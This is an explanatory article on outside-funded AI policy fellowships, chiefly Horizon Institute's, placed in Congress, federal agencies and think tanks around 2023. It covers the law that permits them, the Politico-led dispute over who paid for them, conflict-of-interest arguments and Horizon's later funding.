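# AI policy fellows placed in the US government around 2023, and whether their influence lasted

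## How outside-funded AI fellows came to work in Washington

An AI policy fellowship places a person with technical training in a think tank or a US government office, such as a senator's personal staff, a congressional committee or a federal agency, for a fixed term of usually one or two years. An organization outside government pays the salary, but the fellow takes instructions from the host office and does much the same work as its regular staff. The best-known program belongs to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that grew out of a pilot in 2022. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has called itself Coefficient Giving since late 2025, paid for the pilot. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

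Horizon fellows were already working in Washington in 2023, when political interest in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) rose steeply. That October, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that more than a dozen AI fellows funded by Open Philanthropy were working in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, and portrayed them as part of a web of influence. The dispute over their influence did not settle whether the placements had any effect that lasted after political attention to AI declined.

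### Why Congress borrows technical staff

A member of the House may employ at most eighteen permanent staff, split between Washington and the home district. The same few people answer letters, plan the member's week and follow legislation, so an aide who handles technology usually handles several other subjects too. Specialists are also hard to attract. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation Founders Pledge wrote to persuade donors, put the share of AI PhD graduates who enter government below 1 percent.

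Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give all its committees a shared body of experts on complex technologies. The office did studies at the request of committee heads, under a board of a dozen legislators drawn evenly from both parties. It answered some questions quickly and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on others. Transformer's article *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* puts the office's total output at about 750 reports. The new House majority under Newt Gingrich closed it in 1995 as part of a push for smaller government. At the time it cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. For comparison, Meta and Google together spent $42.5 million on lobbying in a single recent year, according to the same article.

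Congress has rebuilt some of its capacity to assess science and technology. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, its auditing agency, set up a science and technology assessment team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. He attributes the remaining gap to politics. Congress can fund its support agencies at any level it likes, but he says voters tend to believe it already has too many staff, and few members want to argue otherwise.

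The closing of the technology office explains only some of the demand for fellows. The office wrote studies for committees but did not lend staff to senators who needed help with a bill on short notice. Outside fellowships also began before the office closed, soon after it had opened.

### From science fellows to Horizon

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the largest general science society, has run congressional fellowships since 1973. Other societies pay for many of the fellows, who train together through AAAS. IEEE-USA, the American arm of the engineering institute IEEE, supports a one-year place in Congress and sends its fellow to the AAAS orientation each September. Neither IEEE-USA nor Congress provides health insurance, but IEEE-USA notes that many employers continue a fellow's benefits during the year, so the fellowship suits professors and engineers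 who have a job to return to.

TechCongress extended the model to people from the technology industry. In TechCongress' *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), its founder, Travis Moore, traced the idea to 2013, when he had to advise his boss, Representative Henry Waxman, on a difficult House vote on a bill about sharing cyber-threat information. He modeled the program on one that the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation runs for medical professionals. People in Washington liked the idea, but people in Silicon Valley doubted that well-paid engineers would move to Washington. The program is now in its eleventh year, and according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* it has placed 140 people, with sixteen more starting in January 2026. One early fellow, who hoped to work on consumer protection, joined the office of the Speaker of the House,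 where she worked on a broadband bill and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets.

Horizon grew out of a hiring problem at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, had helped to launch. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), that many applicants knew the technology well but were risky to hire because they had no policy experience, and that he had few programs to send them to. Open Philanthropy, already CSET's main funder, agreed to host a trial program because Zwetsloot had no nonprofit of his own, and provided nearly $3 million for the 2022 class.

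Fewer of that class worked inside government than later publicity suggests. Open Philanthropy listed fifteen fellows, ten working on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten of the fifteen went to think tanks, three to executive agencies and two to the Senate. Only three AI fellows worked in government offices: one at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one with a Senate Commerce subcommittee, and one, the astrophysicist Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. Katz's duties included supporting the Senate AI Caucus. The fellows started in the summer of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

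### How a Horizon placement works

The sequence has changed little since the first cohorts. The most detailed description is Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort, which Binghamton University reposted as *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*.

Candidates apply for one of three tracks: Congress, the executive branch or think tanks. They answer written questions, do interviews, give references and complete a short paid work test. Horizon requires knowledge of a technology but not policy experience. Applications for 2027 closed at the end of August 2026, and Horizon plans to make most of its offers by the end of November.

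Training runs from January to March and is part-time and remote so that people can keep their jobs. It covers how the federal government works, memo writing and policy analysis, and ends with a weekend in Washington where the cohort meets people who work on technology policy. In 2023 Zwetsloot described a similar course of about ten weeks that included some teaching on who the players are and how to write for them.

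Matching takes place in April and May. Fellows choose which offices to approach, and Horizon provides introductions, comments on applications and practice interviews. The host office interviews the fellow as it would a job candidate and can refuse. Horizon claims that nearly 100 percent of fellows are matched and that most get several offers. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that nine fellows had gone to Republican congressional offices and six to Democratic ones. Because fellows and offices choose each other, an office that hosts an AI fellow is likely to have cared about AI beforehand, which makes it harder to compare with offices that hosted none.

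Horizon pays fellows from the start of their placement. In 2023 most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000 and junior fellows $70,000, plus a health-insurance stipend. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. The 2027 rates are $130,000 for fellows and $78,000 for junior fellows, plus a $17,000 stipend in place of benefits, and a new senior grade starts at $190,000. Junior fellows serve six months and may go only to think tanks. The others serve twelve months and can renew for a second year. In the early cohorts, a fellow could spend one year at a think tank and the next in Congress.

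During the term, the host office sets the work. Horizon promises in its call that the host will fully supervise and direct the fellow. Congressional offices gave Politico the same account, and a spokesperson for Heinrich said that his fellow always worked under senior aides. Even so, a supervisor who lacks the fellow's knowledge may well depend on the fellow's draft for ideas.

A fellow's funding ends with the fellowship term. The fellow then leaves, finds another outside sponsor, or moves into a regular, government-paid job, a step called conversion. The Senate Commerce Committee, for example, had hired its Horizon AI fellow full-time by October 2023. Zwetsloot described Horizon's mission as helping people enter government and then, where possible, move into public-service careers.

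### Which law allows it

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows in federal agencies, but it does not authorize this for fellows in the offices of Congress. The Politico article said the act covered fellows "working on Capitol Hill or in the federal government," and this claim has shaped most later accounts of the legal position. Fortune (2023) repeated it within days, and the Washington Examiner did so later.

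Congress passed the IPA mainly to strengthen state and local governments with help from federal staff, but within a few years agencies were using it to bring in outsiders. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) explains the law of these assignments in detail. The agency, the outside employer and the individual sign a written agreement for up to two years, which the agency head can extend by two more. If the agency appoints the person, it pays a salary on the government scale. If the person comes on detail, as nearly all incoming assignees do, the outside employer keeps paying the salary, and the agency may reimburse all, some or none of the cost. A detailee must obey federal ethics law but remains an employee of the outside organization, and the assignment ends automatically if that job ends. A fellow at an agency therefore depends on the sponsor for both the pay and the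 right to work there.

Assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) are common. Assignees filled nearly one in eight full-time positions at the National Science Foundation in 2022, and the White House's national AI director under President Biden was also an assignee. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who advised the Biden White House on AI, told the Washington Examiner that Presidents Biden and Trump had both used the IPA to hire AI experts (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*).

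To send people to agencies under the IPA, a nonprofit must have as one of its principal functions providing professional advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. Federal regulations (eCFR) require it to show this with its articles of incorporation, bylaws and proof of tax status. Since 1997, each agency has judged these applications itself and kept its own agreements, which the Office of Personnel Management no longer collects. Anyone who wants a full list of AI fellows in agencies would therefore have to ask each agency. A separate hiring authority, Schedule A(r), lets an agency take fellows onto its own staff for a limited term. *Flexible Hiring Resources for Federal Managers* (Federation of American Scientists, 2023) uses the AAAS program as its example of that route.

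Section 3371 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code defines the federal agencies that may receive an assignee under the IPA. The definition covers executive agencies, military departments, the courts, the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office, the Government Publishing Office, the Architect of the Capitol, the Botanic Garden and the long-closed Office of Technology Assessment, but not the House, the Senate, their committees or their members' offices. The Office of Personnel Management may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office would be an odd addition, and neither Politico nor the Washington Examiner pointed to any such decision. An analyst could therefore join the Congressional Budget Office under the IPA, but a fellow on Heinrich's staff needs some other permission, which the two chambers provide in their own rules.

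Since 1977, House rules have barred private money for official work, and the House Ethics Committee reads the ban as covering free labor too. One exception admits interns and fellows in programs "primarily of educational benefit to the individual," provided that they give no undue advantage to special interests. The committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) also requires the program to be independent of any congressional office. It lets members choose their fellows but not raise money for them, and it bars offices from assigning a fellow work that benefits the sponsor, other than by adding to the fellow's knowledge. In one of its examples, a drug company keeps paying a scientist it employs while she spends a year with the Science Committee, which is acceptable as long as she stays away from legislation that would directly benefit the company.

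That rule fits AI fellowships poorly. It treats the fellow as a student of government, whereas the programs and their supporters present fellows as supplying expertise that the host office lacks. It also assumes that the sponsor has a commercial interest an ethics lawyer can identify. When the sponsor is a philanthropy that cares how Congress treats a whole technology but gains no money from the outcome, it is much harder to say which tasks would benefit it. Enforcement is also weak. The manual requires fellows to follow the House code of conduct, but the House Ethics Committee concedes that House rules cannot technically bind people who are not House employees.

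The Senate relies more on paperwork. Under Rule XLI in the *United States Senate Manual*, anyone who works full-time for an office for more than ninety days in a year without a government job must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The supervisor of anyone with outside pay must also report its source and amount to the ethics committee when the work starts, at the end of every quarter and when the work stops. The Senate Ethics Committee (2021) directs offices to file these forms with the Senate's Office of Public Records. Researchers can use the forms to find when a fellowship ran and who paid for it, though a Horizon fellow's form would presumably name Horizon and not its donors. In 2021, fellows had to file personal financial disclosures only if they earned at least $132,552. A 2023 Horizon salary of $105,000 was below that threshold.

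In January 2023 Senator Chuck Grassley opened a review of how agencies use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, after press reports on jobs that the former Google chief Eric Schmidt had helped to fund. Even if Congress had repealed the act in response, Horizon could have kept placing fellows in the Senate. Two-thirds of its first cohort worked at think tanks, which need no government permission to host fellows.

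### The 2023 surge

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought AI, until then a specialist subject, to general attention. By May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asking senators to license the developers of powerful models, and AI researchers and company leaders had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories were worried about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or permanent loss of human control. Other researchers thought this worry was speculative and feared that it would crowd out work on bias, misinformation and privacy.

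In September Majority Leader Chuck Schumer convened the first of nine AI Insight Forums, closed meetings where senators heard from company heads, researchers and advocates. He worked with Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, on the Judiciary Committee, proposed a separate framework that would require licenses for work on advanced AI. On October 30 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government and assigned agencies dozens of tasks. White House officials soon said a shortage of qualified staff was one of the main obstacles to carrying out the order.

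Horizon fellows were close to much of this activity. Heinrich, Rounds, Young and Blumenthal each hosted one, and Blumenthal's had come straight from OpenAI. Photographs show at least two Horizon AI fellows at the September forum. Young's office told Politico that its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had "limited involvement in AI policymaking." Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. The fellows' attendance and job titles establish little more than that they had access during the surge.

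Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and a critic of Open Philanthropy's priorities, described a feeling in the field that "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention." If that was right, the fellows' effect depended on what lasting changes they could make before Congress lost interest.

### What "AI safety-trained" can fairly mean

A program whose early funder worried about catastrophic AI risk selected, taught and paid the 2023 fellows. People sometimes describe the fellows as trained in AI safety, which is defensible only as a description of who trained and funded them. By Horizon's description, the curriculum is mostly government procedure and policy writing, and it includes no technical training in making AI systems safe.

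Horizon denies screening applicants for their views on long-term risk. Politico found a document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also said there that it valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview, and the passage no longer appears on Horizon's page about the fellowship. Recruitment may still have drawn more applicants concerned about such risks. Horizon advertised a later round in *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where concern about AI catastrophe is common. Three of the fifteen fellow biographies from 2022 list earlier work at research groups that study existential or long-term risks.

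Other details suggest that the fellows did not all share the same outlook. One of the first fellows worked on equity in government technology at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group. The Washington Examiner, in a critical article, reported that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. Each fellow's views have to be judged from that fellow's own writing or conduct.

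### Four claims about a durable legacy

People who say these programs had a lasting effect may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. For example, a committee can hire its fellow and still write the same bill it would have written without the fellow.

The simplest claim is that former fellows stayed in government-paid jobs for years after their terms ended. Both chambers of Congress publish their payrolls, so a researcher can look up former congressional fellows by name. The claim fails if most of them left public payrolls for companies or advocacy groups within two or three years. It is also much weaker if applicants who narrowly missed a place entered government at the same rate, because the fellowship would then have added little to careers already under way. Think tank jobs need a separate count, since most of the first cohort started at think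 tanks.

A stronger claim is that the posts lasted, meaning that an office now has a technical job with its own budget, and a successor takes over when the first holder leaves. This claim would be false if the job disappeared when the fellow left, or if the office filled it only with one free fellow after another, which would suggest that it valued the help but would not pay for it. Zwetsloot set a similar standard when he told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships are "not a long-term solution by themselves" and that government needs the capacity permanently in-house.

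Even if neither the fellow nor the post remained, the knowledge might have spread to colleagues, who now ask lobbyists better questions and know which expert to call. This is the hardest of the four possibilities to test, because it requires some measure of what an office knew before its fellow came. It would be false if long-serving staff in host offices understood AI no better than their counterparts elsewhere, or went back to relying on company briefings after the fellow left. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff in AI policy, told Transformer that aides still come to him with no more instruction than "my boss wants to do something on AI." That is evidence against the knowledge having spread widely through Congress, but he did not separate out the offices that hosted fellows, which may do better.

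The most ambitious claim about the fellows' influence is that some law, rule or budget line still in force contains something it would have lacked without a fellow. Drafts with the same content from before the fellow arrived would undermine that claim, as would matching provisions from offices that had no fellow. The claim would also fail if the provision was repealed, expired or never passed, however much the fellow had contributed. An AI bill from an office with a fellow is weak evidence of the fellow's influence, because senators who already planned AI legislation were the most likely to want an AI fellow.

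## The 2023 dispute over who paid the fellows

In autumn 2023 Politico published two articles by Brendan Bordelon about who funded AI staff in Congress. The October article covered Horizon and its funder, Open Philanthropy. The December article covered a new group of AI fellows at AAAS, the science society, whose backers included Microsoft and OpenAI. Critics of the fellowships still rely on both articles, though some of the claims rest on records and others on the suspicions of people Bordelon interviewed.

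### Horizon and its funder

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that current or former Horizon AI fellows worked in the offices of Senators Heinrich, Rounds, Young and Blumenthal, at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on the staff of the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, and at think tanks. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists the grant for the first cohort as $2,869,940, awarded in January 2022. The grant paid fellows directly, gave money to some of their host organizations and covered the cost of running the program.

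Bordelon compared these placements with much larger grants to institutions that advise Congress. CSET received $55 million from Open Philanthropy before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. The RAND Corporation, a large research organization that does much of its work for the government, received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study AI risks and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants as he saw fit.

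Open Philanthropy had closer ties to Anthropic than to OpenAI. It gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017. Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016, and Asana and OpenAI shared a director. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, an OpenAI rival founded by one of its former executives, in a $124 million round in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, was also Horizon's unpaid board secretary in 2022, according to Horizon's tax return.

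Bordelon's most concrete example of advocacy involved Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, rather than a fellow. In April 2023 Alstott emailed a proposal for licensing advanced AI to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations, and claimed to have shared it with about forty congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesperson said this was because it was not final. The email is good evidence that someone in Open Philanthropy's circle was promoting licensing to Congress, but weak evidence of what Horizon's fellows were doing inside Senate offices.

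### Five companies and a science society

In *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, Bordelon (2023) described six "rapid response" fellows whom AAAS had sent to the Senate that October. Five had doctorates, and two had worked at large technology companies. They went to the Banking Committee and to the offices of Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden of Oregon, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana and Mark Kelly of Arizona. Heinrich and Rounds each already had a Horizon fellow, so each now had two fellows paid by outside organizations.

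The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised its chief executive and also advised OpenAI. Over dinner in July he told Sudip Parikh, the head of AAAS, that the next regular class of fellows would not start until September 2024, which would leave Congress without AI specialists during the months when it was most likely to legislate. He then wrote to friends, many of whom ran companies, to ask for money. Mundie told Politico that he did this on his own initiative, and OpenAI agreed that he had not acted for the company.

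Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the new cohort's funding, and foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest. This was unusual for AAAS, whose regular program gets most of its money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits. None of the five companies contributed to the regular program in 2023, when it placed more than 270 scientists and engineers. Google and OpenAI had never given to AAAS before.

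Horizon contributed $150,000, which Zwetsloot described as leftover general funds. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits' tax filings, records that grant along with $240,000 from Horizon to TechCongress and $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists, a group that places experts in agencies. Zwetsloot and Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, had both responded to the October article by pointing to AAAS and TechCongress as other groups that fund technology fellows in Congress. The practice was common, but Horizon was helping to fund both groups in 2023, which weakens that response.

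### Conflict of interest

Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, objected to both programs. He argued that fellows should not work on subjects where their funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft bills or brief members on topics where the funder might gain. In October he said the AI industry was using Horizon's fellows to insert its own staff into Congress. In December he asked how people would react if Bank of America paid for staff on the Banking Committee.

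The bank comparison fits the AAAS cohort fairly well, because Microsoft and the other donors sell the products that an AI bill would regulate. It fits Horizon badly, because Horizon's money came from a foundation with strong views on AI policy, and the main financial link to the industry was Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic. Moskovitz told Politico that any returns on that stake would go back into his philanthropy. Levine added that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that money did not motivate the funder or its grantees. If Moskovitz keeps his pledge, he gains nothing personally, but his philanthropy would still have more to spend if Anthropic prospered, so the pledge reduces the conflict of interest without removing it.

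Zwetsloot, answering for Horizon, said that the fellowship did not exist to pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk, or direct fellows to particular offices. A few weeks later he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want the fellowship to produce specific policy outcomes. That policy would stop a donor who asked for a particular bill, but not one who believed that staff who understood AI better would come to share the donor's concerns, because such a donor has no reason to ask for anything.

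The August 2022 document that welcomed candidates who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks matches the funder's public statements. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the web page inviting applications for 2023 placements, described the program as a way for people interested in the funder's priority areas to try out policy work. The program sought people with an interest in, experience with or expertise relevant to the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. An expert who thought those effects would be mild could qualify under that wording.

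### Attention drawn away from present harms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had attended the Senate's September forum. She feared that a focus on human extinction would distract Congress from the harms AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, misinformation, copyright violations and loss of privacy. Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the extinction scenarios "speculative science fiction" and thought Congress had a very limited attention span for technology. Civil rights and consumer groups had held a Capitol Hill briefing in late September that Senator Cory Booker attended, but Raji considered them far outmatched in money and coordination.

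Levine replied that Open Philanthropy funded many AI policy groups that did not particularly share its concern about catastrophic risks. A RAND spokesperson said that analysts could and should study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that fellows' work included technology infrastructure in Africa and audits of AI tools for equity.

Neither Politico article contains evidence that an office with a fellow dropped work on bias or privacy. The few descriptions of fellows' duties also do not closely match the charge. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds semiconductor manufacturing and research, including some AI research. The House Science Committee said that its fellow worked on the committee's own priorities, which it listed as innovation, American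 competitiveness, and transparent and fair technology.

However, a fellow could narrow an office's attention without trying to. If a senator's staff has a few hours a week for AI, an adviser who knows a great deal about one kind of risk will influence how they use them. Anyone testing Raji's claim would need to know what the office was doing about AI before the fellow arrived and what similar offices did without one.

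### Concealment

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman from Colorado who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, leading AI firms and effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members prioritize catastrophic risks from AI. Skaggs compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby's use of a supposedly independent foundation to put foreign policy experts in congressional offices. Venkatasubramanian called it "all kind of hidden." Four days after the article appeared, Fortune wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence."

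"Covertly" is too strong, because someone who wanted to know which Senate offices had a Horizon fellow could find out in an afternoon. Bordelon found many of the placements on Horizon's website, which also had the biography showing that Blumenthal's fellow had come from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's entry for the first grant lists all fifteen fellows and their hosts.

The current sums were harder to find. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since the first grant, because the figure depended on how many fellows and hosts chose to extend. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy. A website also does not resolve the practical part of Skaggs's complaint. A lobbyist or constituent who meets a senator's AI aide sees a Senate title, and would have to know that the aide is a fellow before thinking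 to look up who pays them.

### Licensing rules that would protect the leaders

The last of the four charges concerned Blumenthal and Hawley's plan to require licenses for work on advanced AI. Raji expected that only a few companies could meet the licensing conditions, so the rule would strengthen the existing leaders, including the two companies with links to Moskovitz. The suspicion was easy to believe because Altman himself had asked Congress for licensing.

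Levine argued the reverse, that rules aimed at the most capable models would put special costs on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that they would spare start-ups and independent researchers who build less dangerous systems. Bordelon reported that many AI experts disputed this. The disagreement is partly about timing. A rule with a high threshold costs a small company nothing until it tries to catch up with the leaders, when it must pay the full cost. A license could therefore be harmless to most start-ups and still protect the leading firms from new rivals.

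The companies did not agree on licensing, either. In June 2023 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, tweeted that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners." A fellow who helped draft a licensing bill would have been advancing a policy that Altman wanted and Clark opposed. No one showed that a fellow had helped draft one, since Blumenthal's office declined to say.

### How to judge an outside-funded fellowship

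AAAS has paid for congressional fellows since 1973, so outside pay alone does not show that an arrangement is improper. The more important questions are how much control the funder has over the person, the office and the tasks, whether the funder gains from the result, and whether the public can find out who pays.

| Question | Horizon fellows, 2022–23 | AAAS AI fellows, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the funder choose the person? | Partly. Open Philanthropy published the criteria, and Zwetsloot's team screened applicants | No. AAAS chose, though an adviser to two of the donor companies proposed the subject |
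| Does it choose the office? | No. Fellows and offices chose each other | No, according to AAAS and the companies |
| Does it set the tasks? | Not in government offices. Less certain at think tanks with the same funder | No evidence that it did |
| Does it gain from the outcome? | It had policy goals, and Moskovitz had a stake in Anthropic | Yes. All five companies had business that AI laws would affect |
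| Can the public find out who pays? | Names, hosts and the first grant, yes. Later sums, only in part | AAAS gave Politico the companies' names and their combined share, but not each company's amount |

Levine said that Open Philanthropy played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Zwetsloot's team worked for it as consultants. Horizon's 2022 tax return supports him on screening, since it lists reviewing fellowship applications as Horizon's main program expense. But the applicants had answered an advertisement that carried Open Philanthropy's name and described its priorities. The same advertisement made a second term subject to agreement between Open Philanthropy, the fellow and the host, so the funder had a say in renewal after seeing a year of the fellow's work. By October 2023 Levine described extension as a choice for fellows and hosts.

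Supervision by the host office is a weaker safeguard at a think tank than in the Senate. Heinrich's aides did not depend on Open Philanthropy for their jobs, but Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all the funding for CSET, which hosted one of the first fifteen fellows. CSET and RAND both told Politico that donors have no say over their research. That may well be true, but the funder there paid the supervisor as well as the fellow. Critics focused on the congressional offices, although most of the first cohort worked at think tanks.

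The corporate money is a clearer problem than Open Philanthropy's, and the ethics rules handle it poorly. House rules bar an office from giving a fellow work that benefits the sponsor. When five companies give money to AAAS and AAAS pays the fellow, the official sponsor is a science society with nothing to gain. All six AAAS fellows were in the Senate, though, where supervisors must report the source and amount of a fellow's outside pay. A form that names AAAS would satisfy that requirement without mentioning Microsoft or Nvidia.

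Stretton's standard is stricter than either chamber's rules. If Congress applied it evenly, it would also keep IEEE-USA's engineers off technology bills, because IEEE-USA takes positions on technology policy. A narrower rule would be easier to defend. It would require the Senate and House forms to name any donor that supplied more than a set share of the program's money, and bar fellows from working on bills that regulate any company among those donors. Under that rule, the AAAS cohort could not have worked on AI legislation without replacing its corporate funders.

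Public documents contain even less about the fellow's own finances. Horizon's standard salary was below the level at which Senate fellows had to file personal disclosures. A fellow who had come straight from an AI company, as Blumenthal's had, could therefore have held a financial interest in it without any public record of it. No report suggests that any fellow did. For a fellow working on a bill to license AI companies, though, owning shares in one would be a more direct conflict of interest than a foundation's opinions.

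TechCongress tried to avoid the problem by refusing corporate money, which its founder said it had done for the previous two years. Its first backer had been Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. TechCongress also treats an applicant who wants to work only on AI as a warning sign. By contrast, the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had two technology fellows in House offices, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook. The foundation disclosed these donors, but disclosure does not remove a conflict of interest. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Politico that the arrangement was probably legal and "almost certainly" unethical.

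### Horizon's money since 2022

Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna run, pays many of them. Grantable, a database of funders' tax filings, lists an $11,837,990 gift from Good Ventures to Horizon under 2023, but the money almost certainly arrived in 2022. Grantable's date is later because Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* covers a tax year from July 2022 to June 2023. Horizon keeps its accounts by calendar year and reported contributions of $11,937,990 in 2022, exactly the Good Ventures gift plus $100,000 from the related Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Horizon ended December 2022 with $11.8 million in cash.

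Horizon therefore had the money for its 2023 placements before political attention surged. The placements resulted from a decision its funder made when few members of Congress were thinking about frontier AI. The filings also help answer the question Zwetsloot left open. In 2022, Horizon's first year as a separate organization, all the contributions it received came from Open Philanthropy's circle.

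Contributions fell to $3.9 million in 2023. Grantable traces only $140,000 of that to named institutions, most of it from the Guardian of Angels Foundation. The Chronicle mentioned the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund as another supporter. Individuals do not file public returns, so some of the rest may be personal gifts.

Horizon's revenue tripled to $13.1 million in 2024, after the two Politico articles, so the bad publicity evidently did not put donors off. For that year, Grantable lists $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust (with the purpose given as "health"), $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable and $0.3 million from the Daffy Charitable Fund. All three run donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that pass on gifts, so the tax filings name the fund and not the original donor. The three gifts equal about 86 percent of Horizon's 2024 revenue, although the funds' tax years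 may not match Horizon's exactly.

These filings cannot show whether Horizon became less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. The couple could have given through one of the funds, or the money could have come from many people with no link to them. Donors often use such funds for tax reasons rather than secrecy. But Skaggs's charge is harder to answer now than when he made it. In 2022 the public could identify the source of every dollar Horizon received, because private foundations must publish their grants, but it cannot identify the source of most of the 2024 money.

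Grantable also lists a gift of $6,451,344 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, dated 2022, that does not match Horizon's finances. The gifts from Good Ventures and the Action Fund already account for all of Horizon's 2022 contributions, and Horizon took in less than $6,451,344 in all of 2023. Grantable's entries for the three years total $30.1 million, about $0.7 million more than Horizon's entire revenue over the same period, so at least one of them must have the wrong year or amount. Estimates of Horizon's total funding should leave this gift out until someone matches it to a return.

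Horizon spent $5.2 million in 2024 and ended the year with $19.9 million in net assets, enough for nearly four years at that rate. Reserves that large make it easier to turn down a donor who wants something in return. Horizon's board had also changed. By 2024 Cause IQ listed Michael Kratsios, the chief technology officer in Trump's first administration and later the White House science adviser, as a member. His membership is some evidence against the view that Horizon is a closed circle of effective altruists.

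### How the charge changed after 2023

The Washington Examiner revived the case against Horizon in 2025, this time over export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support to limit China's access to the chips. Critics in Politico's coverage had worried about licensing rules that might profit AI companies. Two fellow profiles on Horizon's website mention work on chip export controls, and Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill on chip exports that August, had hosted a fellow. His office did not reply when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had shaped the bill.

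The Examiner documented placements, a funding history and an order of events, but offered no draft, email or witness that connected the fellow to the bill's text. The funding history dated the $11.8 million to 2023 and presented Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy as two separate supporters, which makes the early funding look more varied than it was. For its ethics argument, the paper quoted Stretton's remark about the AI industry inserting staff into Congress, which Politico had published in the same words two years earlier. The remark fits export controls even less well than it fitted licensing, because limits on sales to China can cost the chip industry money.

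The Washington Examiner later wrote about Ben Buchanan, the White House AI adviser, whose funding arrangement was different. Buchanan came to the government from CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Georgetown University kept paying his salary and benefits, but the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers bore the cost. He was also not a Horizon fellow. His case is relevant to the debate about whom the White House chose to listen to, but it is not an example of a donor paying for a government post.

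There is little record of official reaction. Senator Grassley's review of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act began nine months before the first Politico article, so it was not a response to it. The Examiner's critical 2025 article mentions no congressional inquiry, ethics finding or rule change directed at Horizon, any of which would have supported its criticism. Horizon still offers a congressional track to applicants for 2027.

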